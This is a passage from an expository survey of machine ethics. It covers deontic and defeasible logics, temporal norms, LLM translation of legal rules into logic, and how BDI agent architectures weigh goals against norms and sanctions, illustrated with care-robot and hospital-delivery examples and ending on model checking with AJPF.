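Governatori (2014) emphasises in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that norms differ from other constraints on a program because an agent can violate them without making the description of the world inconsistent. If the robot ought to stay out of the bedroom but goes in, it has done wrong, but "the robot ought to stay out" and "the robot went in" are both true. Dennis and colleagues cite Matteo Turilli's contrasting argument that punishment does not deter machines, so ethical concerns should prohibit their actions before they happen. That works only if the prohibition never fails. A robot may enter an occupied bedroom because it wrongly believes the room is empty, and it then needs a norm for what to do next. Such a norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies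 once the robot has violated another obligation.

### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a short, sensible set of norms that standard deontic logic cannot express. A care robot's instructions can have the same structure. The resident wants the robot to stay out of her bedroom, and she doesn't want it talking through the door. If it does come in, she wants to know. Let *e* mean that the robot enters and *a* that it announces itself:

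| | Norm or fact | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot ought not to enter. | O(¬e) |
| 2 | It ought to be that if the robot does not enter, it does not announce itself. | O(¬e → ¬a) |
| 3 | If the robot enters, it ought to announce itself. | e → O(a) |
| 4 | The robot enters. | e |

In standard deontic logic, O(p) and O(p → q) together imply O(q). Lines 1 and 2 therefore imply O(¬a), so the robot ought not to announce itself. Lines 3 and 4 imply O(a), so it ought to. Axiom D rules out having both obligations, yet the four English sentences are plainly consistent. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a governor that relied on these formulas could prove both that the robot must lock the bedroom door and that it must not.

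Giving up axiom D does not help much, because two opposite obligations would still make every statement both obligatory and forbidden in any logic of this family (*Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Another obvious repair is to give lines 2 and 3 the same form, since the obligation operator covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only its second half in line 3. Changing either line to match the other removes the contradiction but makes one of the norms redundant.

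The first way is to rewrite line 3 as O(e → a). This adds nothing, because the formula already follows from line 1. If the robot ought to stay out, then it ought to either stay out or announce itself. By the same argument, it ought to be that if the robot enters, it photographs the resident. The new line 3 also does not oblige a robot already in the bedroom to announce itself. Lines 1 and 2 still imply O(¬a), so the robot ought not to announce itself even after it has entered.

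The second way is to rewrite line 2 as ¬e → O(¬a). In ordinary logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so this formula follows from line 4. The robot now has the right obligation, to announce itself. However, this obligation and line 1 together imply O(¬e ∧ a), an obligation to stay outside and announce itself, which the resident did not want. Philosophers call this result the pragmatic oddity.

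These failures matter because an agent needs its contrary-to-duty norms only after another norm has been violated. A robot that has walked in on the resident should speak up, apologise and leave, but a governor with only the original prohibition cannot direct it to do any of this.

Ethan's ranking avoids the paradox because it compares plans without deriving obligations. Dennis and colleagues point out that all of Ethan's principles apply at the same time, whereas a contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after a violation. A designer could give such an agent the principles "do not enter" and "do not enter silently". The second is redundant in standard deontic logic, but it is useful in a ranking because entering silently violates both principles and entering with an announcement violates only one. However, a ranking cannot make the agent apologize if it isn't already considering a plan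 to do so, because the ranking only compares plans under consideration.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a logical solution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as perhaps the most sophisticated of its kind. They write conditional obligations as O(B/A), meaning that B is obligatory, if possible, wherever A is a settled fact. The robot's norms become O(¬e/⊤), O(¬a/¬e) and O(a/e), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true. The logic derives ideal and actual obligations from these norms, using a separate operator for each. Once it is settled that the robot enters, it ideally ought to stay out and keep quiet, but it actually ought to announce itself. These two conclusions do not contradict each other because they use different operators.

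One objection in the encyclopedia is that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings. Another is that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. A robot could use the actual obligation to choose its next action, and the ideal one to record in a log that it had done wrong.

A more serious difficulty for BDI agents is that Carmo and Jones count an agent's own decisions among the things that settle the facts. A robot firmly committed to entering would lose its actual obligation to stay out even while it was still in the hall. A governor using this logic would have to check the plan before the agent committed to it, or treat the intention as one the agent could still drop.

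### Exceptions and priorities

Norms can also conflict when nobody has broken any. The robot should stay out of an occupied bedroom, but not if the resident has fallen. In classical logic, new facts never cancel an old conclusion, so the robot would still be forbidden to enter after it learned of the fall. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reports that even simple contradictions made it hard for researchers to guarantee the behaviour of early rule-based governors built in formal logic.

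Defeasible deontic logic, which Governatori and others developed, lets one rule override another. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, give the form of a rule as

r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c

Here *r* is the rule's name, *a₁* to *aₙ* are its premises and *c* is its conclusion, which may contain a deontic operator. A separate superiority relation lists which of two conflicting rules prevails. Some rules for the care robot might be:

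```
r1: occupied                      => [F] enter
r2: occupied, fall                => [P] enter
r3: occupied, fall, nurse_inside  => [F] enter
r4: inside                        => [O] announce
r5: asleep                        => [F] announce

r2 > r1
r3 > r2
```

The first rule protects the resident's privacy. The second makes an exception for a fall, and the third restores the prohibition if a nurse is already helping her and needs the space.

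To prove a conclusion, the system first finds a rule for it whose premises all hold. It then examines every rule for the opposite conclusion. It must either discard that rule, because one of its premises fails, or defeat it with a stronger rule that applies. The results for four situations are:

| What the robot believes | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The room is occupied | r1 | Entering is forbidden |
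| The room is occupied and there has been a fall | r1, r2 | Entering is permitted, because r2 defeats r1 |
| The same, with a nurse inside | r1, r2, r3 | Entering is forbidden, because r3 defeats r2 |
| The robot is inside and the resident is asleep | r4, r5 | No conclusion about announcing |

The last result occurs because the superiority relation does not rank `r4` and `r5`. Neither rule defeats the other, so the system proves neither conclusion, whereas standard deontic logic would derive both, producing a contradiction. The governor needs a default for such cases unless someone adds a priority. The resident should decide whether the robot wakes her to tell her that it is in the room, and either `r4 > r5` or `r5 > r4` would record her decision.

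Rules of this kind also avoid Chisholm's contradiction. A rule against talking through the door would have `outside` as a premise, so the system would discard it once the robot was in the bedroom, and only `r4` would apply. The rule would not be redundant either, because the system uses it to derive conclusions and does not treat it as a conditional statement, which would be true whenever its premise was false.

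Ordinary logic can represent exceptions with longer conditions. Governatori describes adding the negation of the exception's condition to the general rule. The first rule would then forbid entry if the room is occupied and there has been no fall. Accounting for the nurse means editing the rule again, so that it forbids entry if the room is occupied and either there has been no fall or a nurse is inside. With defeasible rules, the engineer only adds `r3` and its priority, but nobody can tell from `r1` alone when the robot must stay out. The normative supervisor, a filter for learned agents, also uses defeasible logic.

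### Deadlines and lasting duties

The bedroom rules concern one moment at a time, but many duties last for a while. Governatori distinguishes achievement obligations from maintenance obligations. The agent must fulfil an achievement obligation, such as reminding the resident about her tablet before ten o'clock, at least once while it is in force. It must fulfil a maintenance obligation, such as keeping the camera off while she dresses, the whole time it is in force. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe conditional norms of both kinds in *Reasoning about Normative Update*. Such a norm takes effect when a condition becomes true and remains in force until the system reaches a deadline state, and an agent that violates it incurs a sanction.

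Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express these patterns. It describes runs, which are sequences of states, using operators such as □φ (φ holds from now on), ◇φ (φ holds now or later) and φ U ψ (φ holds until ψ does). The duty to give the reminder becomes:

□(falls_due → (¬ten_oclock U reminded))

In words, whenever the tablet falls due, the robot reminds the resident before ten o'clock. Such formulas are easy to get slightly wrong. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) warns that an agent may satisfy a deadline norm with an action it took before the norm became active. If the robot stores `reminded` as a lasting belief instead of a momentary event, yesterday's reminder will satisfy today's duty.

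Temporal norms can also specify what an agent should do when a norm is violated. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* proposes a temporal logic called A-ILTL for agents that check themselves as they run. The designer specifies which events trigger a check, what condition should hold during an interval and, optionally, what the agent should do if the condition does not hold. The remedy can be an ordinary action, such as sending a late reminder, or a change to the agent itself, such as replacing a component.

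Governatori doubted that LTL was suitable for norms at all. He illustrated his objection with a fictional Privacy Act, based on Australian law, which has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Someone who collects it illegally can make up for this by destroying it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

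Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it compensates for breaking Section 1, but the company has still violated Section 3 because it never had permission to collect personal information.

Governatori tried translating prohibitions with □ and permissions with ◇, because these operators are related in the same way as O and P. Let *A* mean that the company collects personal information. The prohibition in Section 1 becomes □¬A, and the duty to compensate should start when the company violates it. But the condition for that duty, □¬A ∧ A, can never be true, because it requires that the company never collects the information and is collecting it now. A care robot would have the same problem if its duty to announce itself depended on "I never enter and I have entered".

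He therefore added a special operator for compensation, but Section 3 was still a problem. He wrote it as □¬A → □¬D and ◇A → ◇D. The first formula is true whatever the company does with medical information, because the company collected personal information. The second is true because it collected both. All the formulas hold on a run in which the company has broken the law.

In reply, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", they argue, so ◇ was the wrong operator for it. They describe the legal and illegal runs directly, with *C* for a court order and *B* for destroying the personal information:

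| Type of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Compliant after compensation | ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □((¬C ∧ A) → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))) |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas, and the company's run satisfies the last one. Alechina and colleagues note that ◇B allows the company to wait indefinitely before destroying the information, and that a real law would set a time limit.

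Their reply shows that LTL can separate legal runs from illegal ones. However, permission no longer appears in the formulas, because Alechina and colleagues worked out themselves that collecting medical information is legal only with a court order. If parliament later allowed companies to collect personal information with consent, Section 3 of the Act would automatically cover the new permission, but an engineer would have to find and change each formula that mentions *C*. Governatori wanted a language for norms to represent permissions as fully as obligations. A sensible compromise is to write and maintain norms as defeasible rules, then derive temporal formulas from them for a model checker.

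### From principles to observable facts

Every rule in these logics depends on basic statements such as `occupied` and `fall`, and someone has to decide what makes them true. Dennis and colleagues borrow the distinction between formal and substantive principles from moral philosophy. A formal principle, such as "do not harm people", applies everywhere but does not mention any particular situation. It becomes substantive when someone specifies which observable outcome would breach it in a given context, such as landing.

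The team wrote the substantive principles for each phase of flight directly into the prototype and left out their links to the formal principles. This was simpler, but the program does not record that "do not collide with people" comes from "do not harm people", so a reviewer cannot use it to check whether the list for landing covers every way an aircraft could harm someone.

Writing the principles by hand also assumes that designers know every context in advance. Overlapping contexts already leave gaps in Ethan's ranking, and in an unknown context the agent has no substantive principles. To handle unknown contexts, Dennis and colleagues suggested representing each context as an agent. On entering a new context, the aircraft would send its formal principles to the local agent, which would reply with the outcomes that violate them in that context. As with Ethan's planner, the aircraft would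 not share its ranking.

A care robot that accompanied a resident to hospital could send "respect privacy" to the ward's agent and receive "do not pass a drawn curtain" in reply. The team acknowledged that both agents would need the same understanding of privacy. The robot would also depend on whoever programmed the ward's agent. If that agent left out a rule, the robot could intrude on someone's privacy even if it ranked its principles correctly.

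Legal theory has a related distinction. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates regulative norms, which direct behaviour, from constitutive norms, which determine what counts as an adult, an employee or some other legal category. The robot could have one rule of each kind:

```
door_closed, resident_inside  => private
private                       => [F] enter
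```

If the resident moves to a room with a curtain instead of a door, an engineer has to change only the first rule. If every prohibition contained `door_closed`, the engineer would have to find and change them all. In the same work, GPT-4 similarly hard-coded a classification into a rule when it should have used a constitutive norm.

Some principles are hard to reduce to observable facts. Nallur's survey found that no known ethical governor could infer whether a response was proportionate. Arkin's aircraft used a table of acceptable damage instead of making this inference. Nallur also notes that designers of rule-based systems must decide beforehand which rules to include, so the systems handle new situations poorly. He suggests developing ethics for particular domains as an intermediate step.

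Even a concrete statement like `fall` needs a sensor that can detect a fall. If the resident slips quietly onto a thick carpet, the robot has no evidence of a fall, so the system discards `r2`, and `r1` keeps the robot outside while she lies on the floor.

### Translating written rules automatically

Writing norms in logic by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages of law a day. Experienced coders also disagree. In an earlier experiment, three of them translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. Working independently, they produced rules with the same meaning only about 3% of the time. After they agreed on a set of terms, the figure was still only between 26% and 53%.

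Horner and colleagues tested whether large language models could do this work, using part of Australia's consumer protection code for telecommunications. They compared the models' output with 52 rules written by experts. Precision is the share of a model's rules that matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion, and recall is the share of expert rules that the model reproduced:

| Model and method | Precision | Recall |
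|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages together | 81% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all passages together | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, best version after extra training | 80% | 69% |

The models always distinguished correctly between obligation, permission and prohibition, but they made more mistakes in the conditions. When GPT-4o worked on one passage at a time, 42 of its 47 rules had a conclusion that matched an expert rule, but only 32 also had matching conditions. The models also used different names for the same fact. One rule might refer to `resolveIn15Days` and another to `resolvedBy15Days`, and a reasoner would not connect them. One rule allowed a supplier to close a complaint if it had complied with certain other clauses, but the translations of those clauses never established compliance, so the condition could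 never hold.

The scores probably understate the quality of some translations because the scoring matched rules one to one. A model lost points if it split one expert rule into several correct ones or included a valid rule that the experts had missed. But Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation because the passages seldom needed it, so the test provides no evidence that a model can work out that a fall should override privacy. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released stronger models, so these figures may be out of date.

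A more recent system, described in *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026), was less reliable at identifying the type of norm, doing so correctly 86.9% of the time. It used language models to translate a university's policies, which contained 443 rules, into logic. Its main method translated 79.2% of the rules. The rest needed a fallback, mostly because they contained long lists of conditions and embedded bullet points. None of the rules appeared to need a more expressive logic than the one used, although the system recorded exceptions without reasoning about them.

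The system did much worse on 200 clauses from lease contracts. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.810 to 0.370, and its score for permissions was only 0.038. Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute this to wording. Leases often grant permission with "shall be entitled", while the system's instructions treat "shall" as a sign of obligation. A care robot whose software made this mistake might treat "the robot shall be entitled to enter if the resident calls" as a duty to enter. The researchers expect a vocabulary tailored to leases to help. In a separate test on 15 data-protection rules, a tailored vocabulary increased the number of exactly matching property names from 1 to 11.

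Fluent translations can also contain subtle legal errors. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), legal experts reviewed ChatGPT-5's translation of the article of EU data protection law on when personal data may lawfully be processed. The model added subsidiary rules that consent must be freely given and open to withdrawal, but omitted the requirement that consent requests use clear language. It also attached some general principles to only one rule, although they applied to all the rules. The review did not measure how often such errors occurred.

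A second language model can check the translation, but it raises false alarms. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model checked whether the original sentence stated each extracted rule. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of correct rules granting access, 8.7% of correct prohibitions (only two of 23) and 25.9% of correct obligations. It also missed the most common real error, in which the translation recorded a permission or duty merely as one item belonging to another. This error left no rule for the model to check. Simple hand-written checks were better at finding it, and one flagged 11 sentences, 10 of which contained errors.

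These studies used laws, contracts, codes and institutional policies, whose drafters generally try to spell out conditions and exceptions. A resident who tells her robot not to come in "unless you have to" gives the translator much less detail about when the exception applies.

Engineers could skip the translation and let a language model apply the written rules directly. However, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that language models perform well on shallow rules but poorly on three-level chains of exceptions, such as the one formed by `r1`, `r2` and `r3`. A logic engine handles such chains reliably, but if the rules are wrong it produces "incorrect but deterministic results". The paper therefore recommends that experts write test cases, including unusual ones, and that engineers deploy the rules only if they pass these tests. The four situations in the bedroom table could serve as tests.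 They would reveal a missing exception for falls but not one for smoke, because none of them involves a fire.

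## When goals conflict with norms

A logic of norms can establish that an agent must not enter a room, but an agent with a reason to enter still has to decide whether to obey. Suppose a hospital robot has medicine to deliver to a patient on a ward that the hospital has closed because of an infection. The robot cannot achieve its goal without violating the norm against entering. BDI designs differ mainly in whether the importance of the delivery affects the robot's decision.

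### Which attitude wins

*The BOID Architecture*, by Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, treats obligations as a fourth attitude alongside beliefs, intentions and desires. Each attitude has its own component, which draws conclusions from the current situation. When conclusions conflict, the agent keeps the one whose component comes earlier in a fixed order. The agent also feeds conclusions back into the components so that it can consider all the effects of an action before committing to it. For example, if the robot provisionally decides to enter the ward, it can work out that it will have to disinfect its wheels afterwards.

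Give the robot one obligation, to stay out if the ward is closed, and one desire, to go in if medicine is due. It has no intentions yet. Two possible orders give opposite results:

| Component | Beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires | Beliefs, desires, intentions, obligations |
|---|---|---|
| First | The ward is closed and medicine is due | The ward is closed and medicine is due |
| Second | Stay out | Go in |
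| Third | Nothing to add | Nothing to add |
| Fourth | "Go in" conflicts, so the robot rejects it | "Stay out" conflicts, so the robot rejects it |
| Result | The robot stays out | The robot goes in |

Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, define an agent's type by how it resolves conflicts among its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. An agent that puts obligations before desires is social, and one that does the reverse is selfish. These four components can be ordered in 24 ways, six of which put beliefs first. Agents with these six orders are realistic, because their desires never override their beliefs.

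The ranking of intentions matters if the hospital closes the ward while the robot is already on its way. A robot that ranks obligations above intentions turns back, while one that ranks intentions higher carries on into the ward, even if it would never have set out after the closure.

An order over whole components does not depend on what a particular obligation or desire is about. The social robot obeys a rule against parking in the corridor even if a patient urgently needs insulin, and the selfish robot breaks quarantine to deliver a vitamin tablet. The architecture also settles the conflict when it chooses goals, which it then passes to a standard planner. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) later extended the architecture to make explicit how an agent adopts future goals, prioritises them and forms intentions.

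### Changing the plans

Meneguzzi and Luck had the agent change its plan library instead. When their agent accepts a new norm while running, it creates new plans to fulfil obligations and suppresses existing plans that would violate prohibitions. They implemented this in AgentSpeak. After the closure, the delivery robot would suppress the plan that goes through the ward door and keep any plan that uses a hatch or a nurse.

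In its comparison of earlier systems, *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* points out that the agent cannot deliberately violate a norm. If the only delivery plan goes through the door, the robot cannot deliver the insulin, however urgently the patient needs it.

### Sanctions as prices

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) introduced N-2APL, a BDI language that lets an agent violate a norm and accept the sanction. An organisation, such as the hospital, sends the agent its obligations and prohibitions, each with a sanction. The programmer ranks goals and sanctions on a single priority scale. A prohibition has the same priority as its sanction, and a plan has the same priority as the goal it achieves.

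Let *V* be the set of prohibitions that a plan π would violate. Provided there is time for the plan, the agent may execute it if

priority(π) ≥ the highest priority of any prohibition in *V*

Suppose the sanction for entering the closed ward is a day out of service, which the programmer has given a priority of 6. N-Jason, a related language from Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014), in *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents*, requires the intention's priority to be strictly higher than that of the prohibition against it. The two languages therefore differ when the priorities are equal:

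| Delivery | Priority | N-2APL robot | N-Jason robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | 2 | Drops the plan | Drops the plan |
| Antibiotic | 6 | Enters the ward | Drops the plan |
| Insulin | 9 | Enters the ward | Enters the ward |

The robot will therefore violate the norm if a goal's priority is high enough. If someone raises the vitamin tablet's priority to 7, the robot will take the tablet into the ward, even though neither the infection nor the patient's need has changed.

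The N-2APL agent compares its goal only with the most serious prohibition it would violate. If entering the ward also breaks two rules of priority 5, it still takes the antibiotic in. Like Ethan's designers, Alechina and colleagues assume that lesser violations never add up to a more serious one. Their example is a researcher who owes reviews to a major conference and to some workshops. She can rank how much a late review for each would damage her reputation, but she cannot say how many late workshop reviews would do as much damage as one late conference review.

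This assumption also keeps the agent's reasoning fast. Finding the best set of plans is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. N-2APL instead considers plans from the highest priority down and keeps each one that fits, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of plans. The result can be wasteful. If one long delivery and two short ones have equal priority, and the long one leaves no time for the others, the agent may choose it and complete one delivery instead of two.

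Alechina and colleagues also prove that the agent's reasoning becomes intractable if prohibitions have real-time deadlines, so N-2APL uses prohibitions without an end date. If the hospital plans to reopen the ward at six and the medicine is not due until seven, the robot should wait, but the scheduler has no information about the reopening time.

Obligations have deadlines, and the agent meets them to avoid sanctions. Suppose the hospital obliges the robot to deliver the medicine by ten. At one minute past ten the sanction is unavoidable, so the N-2APL agent drops its delivery plan. This is rational for an agent whose only aim is to avoid sanctions, but the patient still needs the medicine. A programmer could correct this by adding a separate goal to deliver the medicine even after the deadline.

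Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues connected N-2APL to 2OPL, a language for programming organisations, so that agents could deliberate about norms imposed by an organisation that was itself a running program. N-Jason is designed for agents that receive norms they were not programmed to expect. If the ward sends the robot an obligation to disinfect its wheels, the interpreter searches the robot's library for a plan that does this and, if it finds one, adds the obligation as a goal. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting behaviour may surprise the agent's programmer.

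### Prices and constraints

A hard constraint, such as a prohibition in Arkin's governor, applies whatever the delivery's priority. Nallur notes that satisfying a constraint makes it mathematically certain that the system will never reach a particular state, which he considers useful where a violation would have extremely serious consequences.

A programmer could imitate a constraint in N-2APL by ranking one prohibition above every goal. The protection would last only until someone added a goal with a higher priority. In a hospital where each department sets the priorities of its own deliveries, departments would have a reason to keep raising them. An error in a single priority could also put a goal above the prohibition.

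It is also unclear what a sanction means for a robot. A day out of service deters the delivery robot only because its programmer gave that outcome a numerical priority. This number represents the penalty to the robot, and it reflects the danger to other patients only if the programmer sets it to do so. Two hospitals could impose the same sanction for the same offence and get different behaviour because their robots' programmers chose different priorities.

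The argument for prices is that people who write norms rarely foresee every case. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* gives the example of people who left home during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they had to see their families. The paper treats norms as valuable partly because agents can violate them when obeying would have unacceptable consequences. Prices seem reasonable for a rule such as a corridor speed limit, which a hospital would rather have broken than have a defibrillator arrive late. They are harder to defend for quarantine, because the patients who bear the risk of infection do not receive the payment.

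### Paying the fare

Few BDI studies keep the norm the same and vary how much the agent values compliance. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* does this with an agent that can walk, drive, share a ride or use public transport to get to work. Public transport requires a ticket. The designers turn this norm into a goal with three plans: buy a ticket, travel without one, or do nothing because the norm does not apply. They link this goal to the agent's plan for using public transport, so the agent has to consider the ticket before it travels.

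The agent chooses among plans by comparing their valuings, which are descriptions such as "fast" or "medium cost". The designers took this approach from *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, which models plan selection based on a user's values. Cranefield and colleagues wanted agents to explain their decisions in terms of the moral values involved, and to understand the user's priorities well enough to support her.

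In the travel example, an agent that values sustainability treats a sustainable option as one step faster than it really is. Public transport then ties with driving on speed, and the agent compares costs. A ticket costs 1 and the expected fine is 1.5, which allows for the chance of not being caught. The agent multiplies the cost of the ticket by a factor that is below 1 if it values spending on the public good. The published situations include these:

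| Agent's circumstances | Factor | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does not value sustainability, has a car | Irrelevant | Drives |
| Does not value sustainability, has no car | Irrelevant | Shares a ride |
| Values sustainability | 0.5 | Takes public transport and buys a ticket |
| Values sustainability | 2 | Takes public transport without a ticket |
| Values sustainability, has a car that is cheap to run | 1 | Drives |

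At a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5, which is less than the expected fine, so the agent buys it. At a factor of 2, the ticket counts as 2, which is more than the fine, so the agent knowingly breaks the rule. The choice changes at 1.5, where the ticket's adjusted price equals the expected fine. In the last row, the agent avoids the conflict by driving, which is cheaper than either the ticket or the fine. Without the ticket rule, it would have taken public transport.

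The agent that does not value sustainability never breaks the ticket rule, because it does not use public transport. Counting violations alone would make it look more law-abiding than the agent that values sustainability but travels without a ticket. Any test of whether agents obey norms therefore also has to record whether their goals gave them a reason to disobey.

These results follow directly from the numbers the designers entered, and each situation involves a single agent. They show that the mechanism can comply with a norm, violate it or choose another plan, but not how often an agent with realistic goals would do each. Cardoso and colleagues also varied weights in their radiation grid, but they compared safety with autonomy, which are both ethical considerations.

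Valuings do not have to be numbers, and the preferences between them may leave some options unranked, so a programmer does not have to put a missed dose and a risk of infection on a single scale. However, the agent treats an option as "best" if no other option is preferred to it. If nobody has stated a preference between entering the closed ward and waiting outside, both are best, and the interpreter chooses between them with its ordinary selection rule. In many systems, that rule picks the plan that comes first in the file.

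The method also has trouble with prohibitions on states. To avoid being in a closed ward, an agent has to predict which plans would put it there, which ordinary BDI platforms do not do. The designers suggest prohibiting the action that leads to the state, such as going through the ward door. This would not help a robot already inside when the ward closed. N-2APL avoids the problem by assuming that the agent has a list of the effects of every action in each plan.

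### Judging an action by several principles

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier's *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* describes a BDI agent that separately evaluates what it wants, what it can do and what is moral before deciding what is right. The agent identifies actions that would satisfy its desires and those whose conditions it believes hold. It then labels actions as moral or immoral, using rules about the values they support. It combines these judgements using ethical principles, and follows the principle it most prefers among those that at least one action satisfies.

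*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), a related project report, explains why morality and rightness need separate steps. Its example is a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. Stealing may be bad under a moral rule, yet some philosophers would accept this theft. Boissier and colleagues also argue that a single principle is sometimes not enough to choose between two options, so an agent needs several.

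In the asset-management test, the agents that used this process had three principles, in order of preference:

1. An action is right if it is possible, desirable, moral and not immoral.
2. An action is right if it is possible, desirable and not immoral.
3. An action is right if it is possible, moral, not immoral and not undesirable.

An action can be both moral and immoral if it supports one value and goes against another. The agents believed that the French electricity company EDF produced nuclear energy. Under their rules, trading its shares went against promoting renewable energy but supported the fight against climate change. All three principles exclude immoral actions, so this conflict had the same effect as a prohibition.

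Cointe and colleagues simulated a market with ten randomly trading agents for each asset, eight speculators without ethics, and two ethical agents. Each began with a random portfolio worth about €500. The ethical agents used the same price signals as the speculators to decide which trades were desirable. The published chart shows one ethical agent, which traded most often in Legrand, an electrical equipment company with an environmental label. When no moral trade was available, it traded other shares that its rules did not condemn.

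The agent's holding of EDF shares never changed. It had received the shares at the start and could not sell them, because its rules made any trade in them immoral. An investor who objected to nuclear energy would probably have wanted to sell them. The rules also made selling shares in Legrand as moral as buying them, since the morality of a trade depended on the company involved and not on whether the agent was buying or selling.

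The simulation illustrates how the principles affect an agent's trades, but it does not measure how much profit the agent gives up by following them. Cointe and colleagues said they could not yet evaluate the effect on financial performance with a realistic trading strategy.

In the hospital example, the three principles would keep the robot out of the ward, assuming its rules label breaking quarantine as immoral. Passing the medicine through a hatch would satisfy the second principle if no rule condemned it. Without a hatch, no delivery would be right, however urgent. A designer could add a principle that allows the least serious violation. Cointe and colleagues mention a principle of this kind for traders, which favours the most profitable action that breaks as few rules as possible.

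### A check before each action

The metalevel rules in *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* intervene later, when the agent is about to act. A metalevel rule is a rule about the agent's own actions and goals. In simplified notation, the two main types are:

```
solve(execute(Act)) :-
    present_context(C), agent_role(R),
    allowed(C, R, Act), ethical(C, R, Act).

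solve_not(execute(Act)) :-
    present_context(C), ethical_exception(C, Act).
```

The agent can carry out an action only if the action's `solve` rule succeeds, where the designer has defined one, and no `solve_not` rule succeeds. Whether an action is permitted can depend on the context. In a video game, a character may shoot an enemy, but a citizen who meets a suspected criminal in the street may only shout, call the police or defend herself. A police officer may also make an arrest. On the ward, a rule could admit a robot when it is acting as an emergency courier but not when it is collecting laundry.

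No goal has a high enough priority to override these rules, so raising the priority of the laundry would not make the agent open the door. The rules resemble Arkin's governor in this, but they belong to the agent's own program and can refer to its goals and role. The difficult part is the predicate `ethical`, which the designer has to define or the agent has to learn from annotated cases. If no metalevel rule covers an action, the agent performs it without an ethical check.

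Like any filter applied late, these rules can interrupt a plan halfway. If the interpreter blocks the step "enter the ward" but continues with "put down the medicine", the robot will leave the insulin in the corridor. A blocked step therefore has to make the whole plan fail.

### When every option violates something

Suppose the patient needs insulin, the ward is closed, there is no hatch, and the hospital also obliges the robot to deliver on time. Whatever the robot does will violate a norm. The simplest response is to do nothing, as Arkin's governor does with its null response. This is predictable and easy to check, and it guarantees the robot will not carry the infection to another ward, but the patient misses a dose. The trading agent's unsold EDF shares were a milder case of the same problem.

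A robot that takes the least bad option will deliver the insulin if it ranks a missed dose as worse than a breach of quarantine. It will act on that ranking even if the difference is slight or the ranking is mistaken. Without a limit on how unethical a plan may be, an agent whose plans keep failing can also move on to worse ones, as happens in Ethan.

An N-2APL agent can drop the goal instead. The robot is then free to make its other deliveries, which it couldn't do while waiting at the door, but there may be nobody trying to get insulin to the patient. Lee and colleagues planned to make N-Jason detect violations that occur when its scheduler drops a goal derived from a norm. A hospital would need at least this kind of detection, along with a message to the ward.

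Asking a person is attractive because a nurse may have information the robot lacks, such as whether the ward already has insulin. Nallur warns that involving people may not scale and could slow rescue and treatment after a large accident. He also describes an early medical system by Anderson and colleagues that left every decision to a person. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save his life, the software might advise the nurse to try again to change his mind, but she could ignore the advice. The system was a proof of concept that its developers never tested with users in a real clinic.

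A nurse who receives dozens of requests during a night shift may start approving them without much thought, or may not answer at all. The robot therefore needs a time limit and a default for when no reply comes. The default must be one of the other three responses, depending on the medicine. With a vitamin tablet, the robot can cancel the delivery and leave a message. With insulin, it should contact a second nurse early enough for someone already inside the ward to come to the door well before the dose is due.

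## Verifying the governor and its rules

A robot may first have to weigh an insulin delivery against a quarantine on a night shift, when nobody is watching. Tests can show what it does in the cases its designers thought of. Researchers working on BDI agents have relied more on model checking, which covers every case that a model of the agent can reach, and they have proved several times that a governor follows its rules. These proofs don't show that the rules are right. One research team wrote rules for a smart home that seemed sensible, then found that the home would not evacuate in a fire.

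### How AJPF explores an agent

Most of these proofs use Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program in a modified virtual machine that can return to an earlier state and try another path. The interpreters for Gwendolen and several other BDI languages are written in Java, so AJPF can run an agent inside its interpreter and follow every path that the agent and interpreter can take.

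The paths branch mainly because the agent can perceive different things. Engineers list the facts that could reach the agent from outside, then replace the outside world with a component that supplies those facts in every combination. As Bremner and colleagues describe it, the agent runs until it needs information, receives one set of facts, and continues until it finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined. AJPF then returns to the last point where information arrived and supplies a different set.

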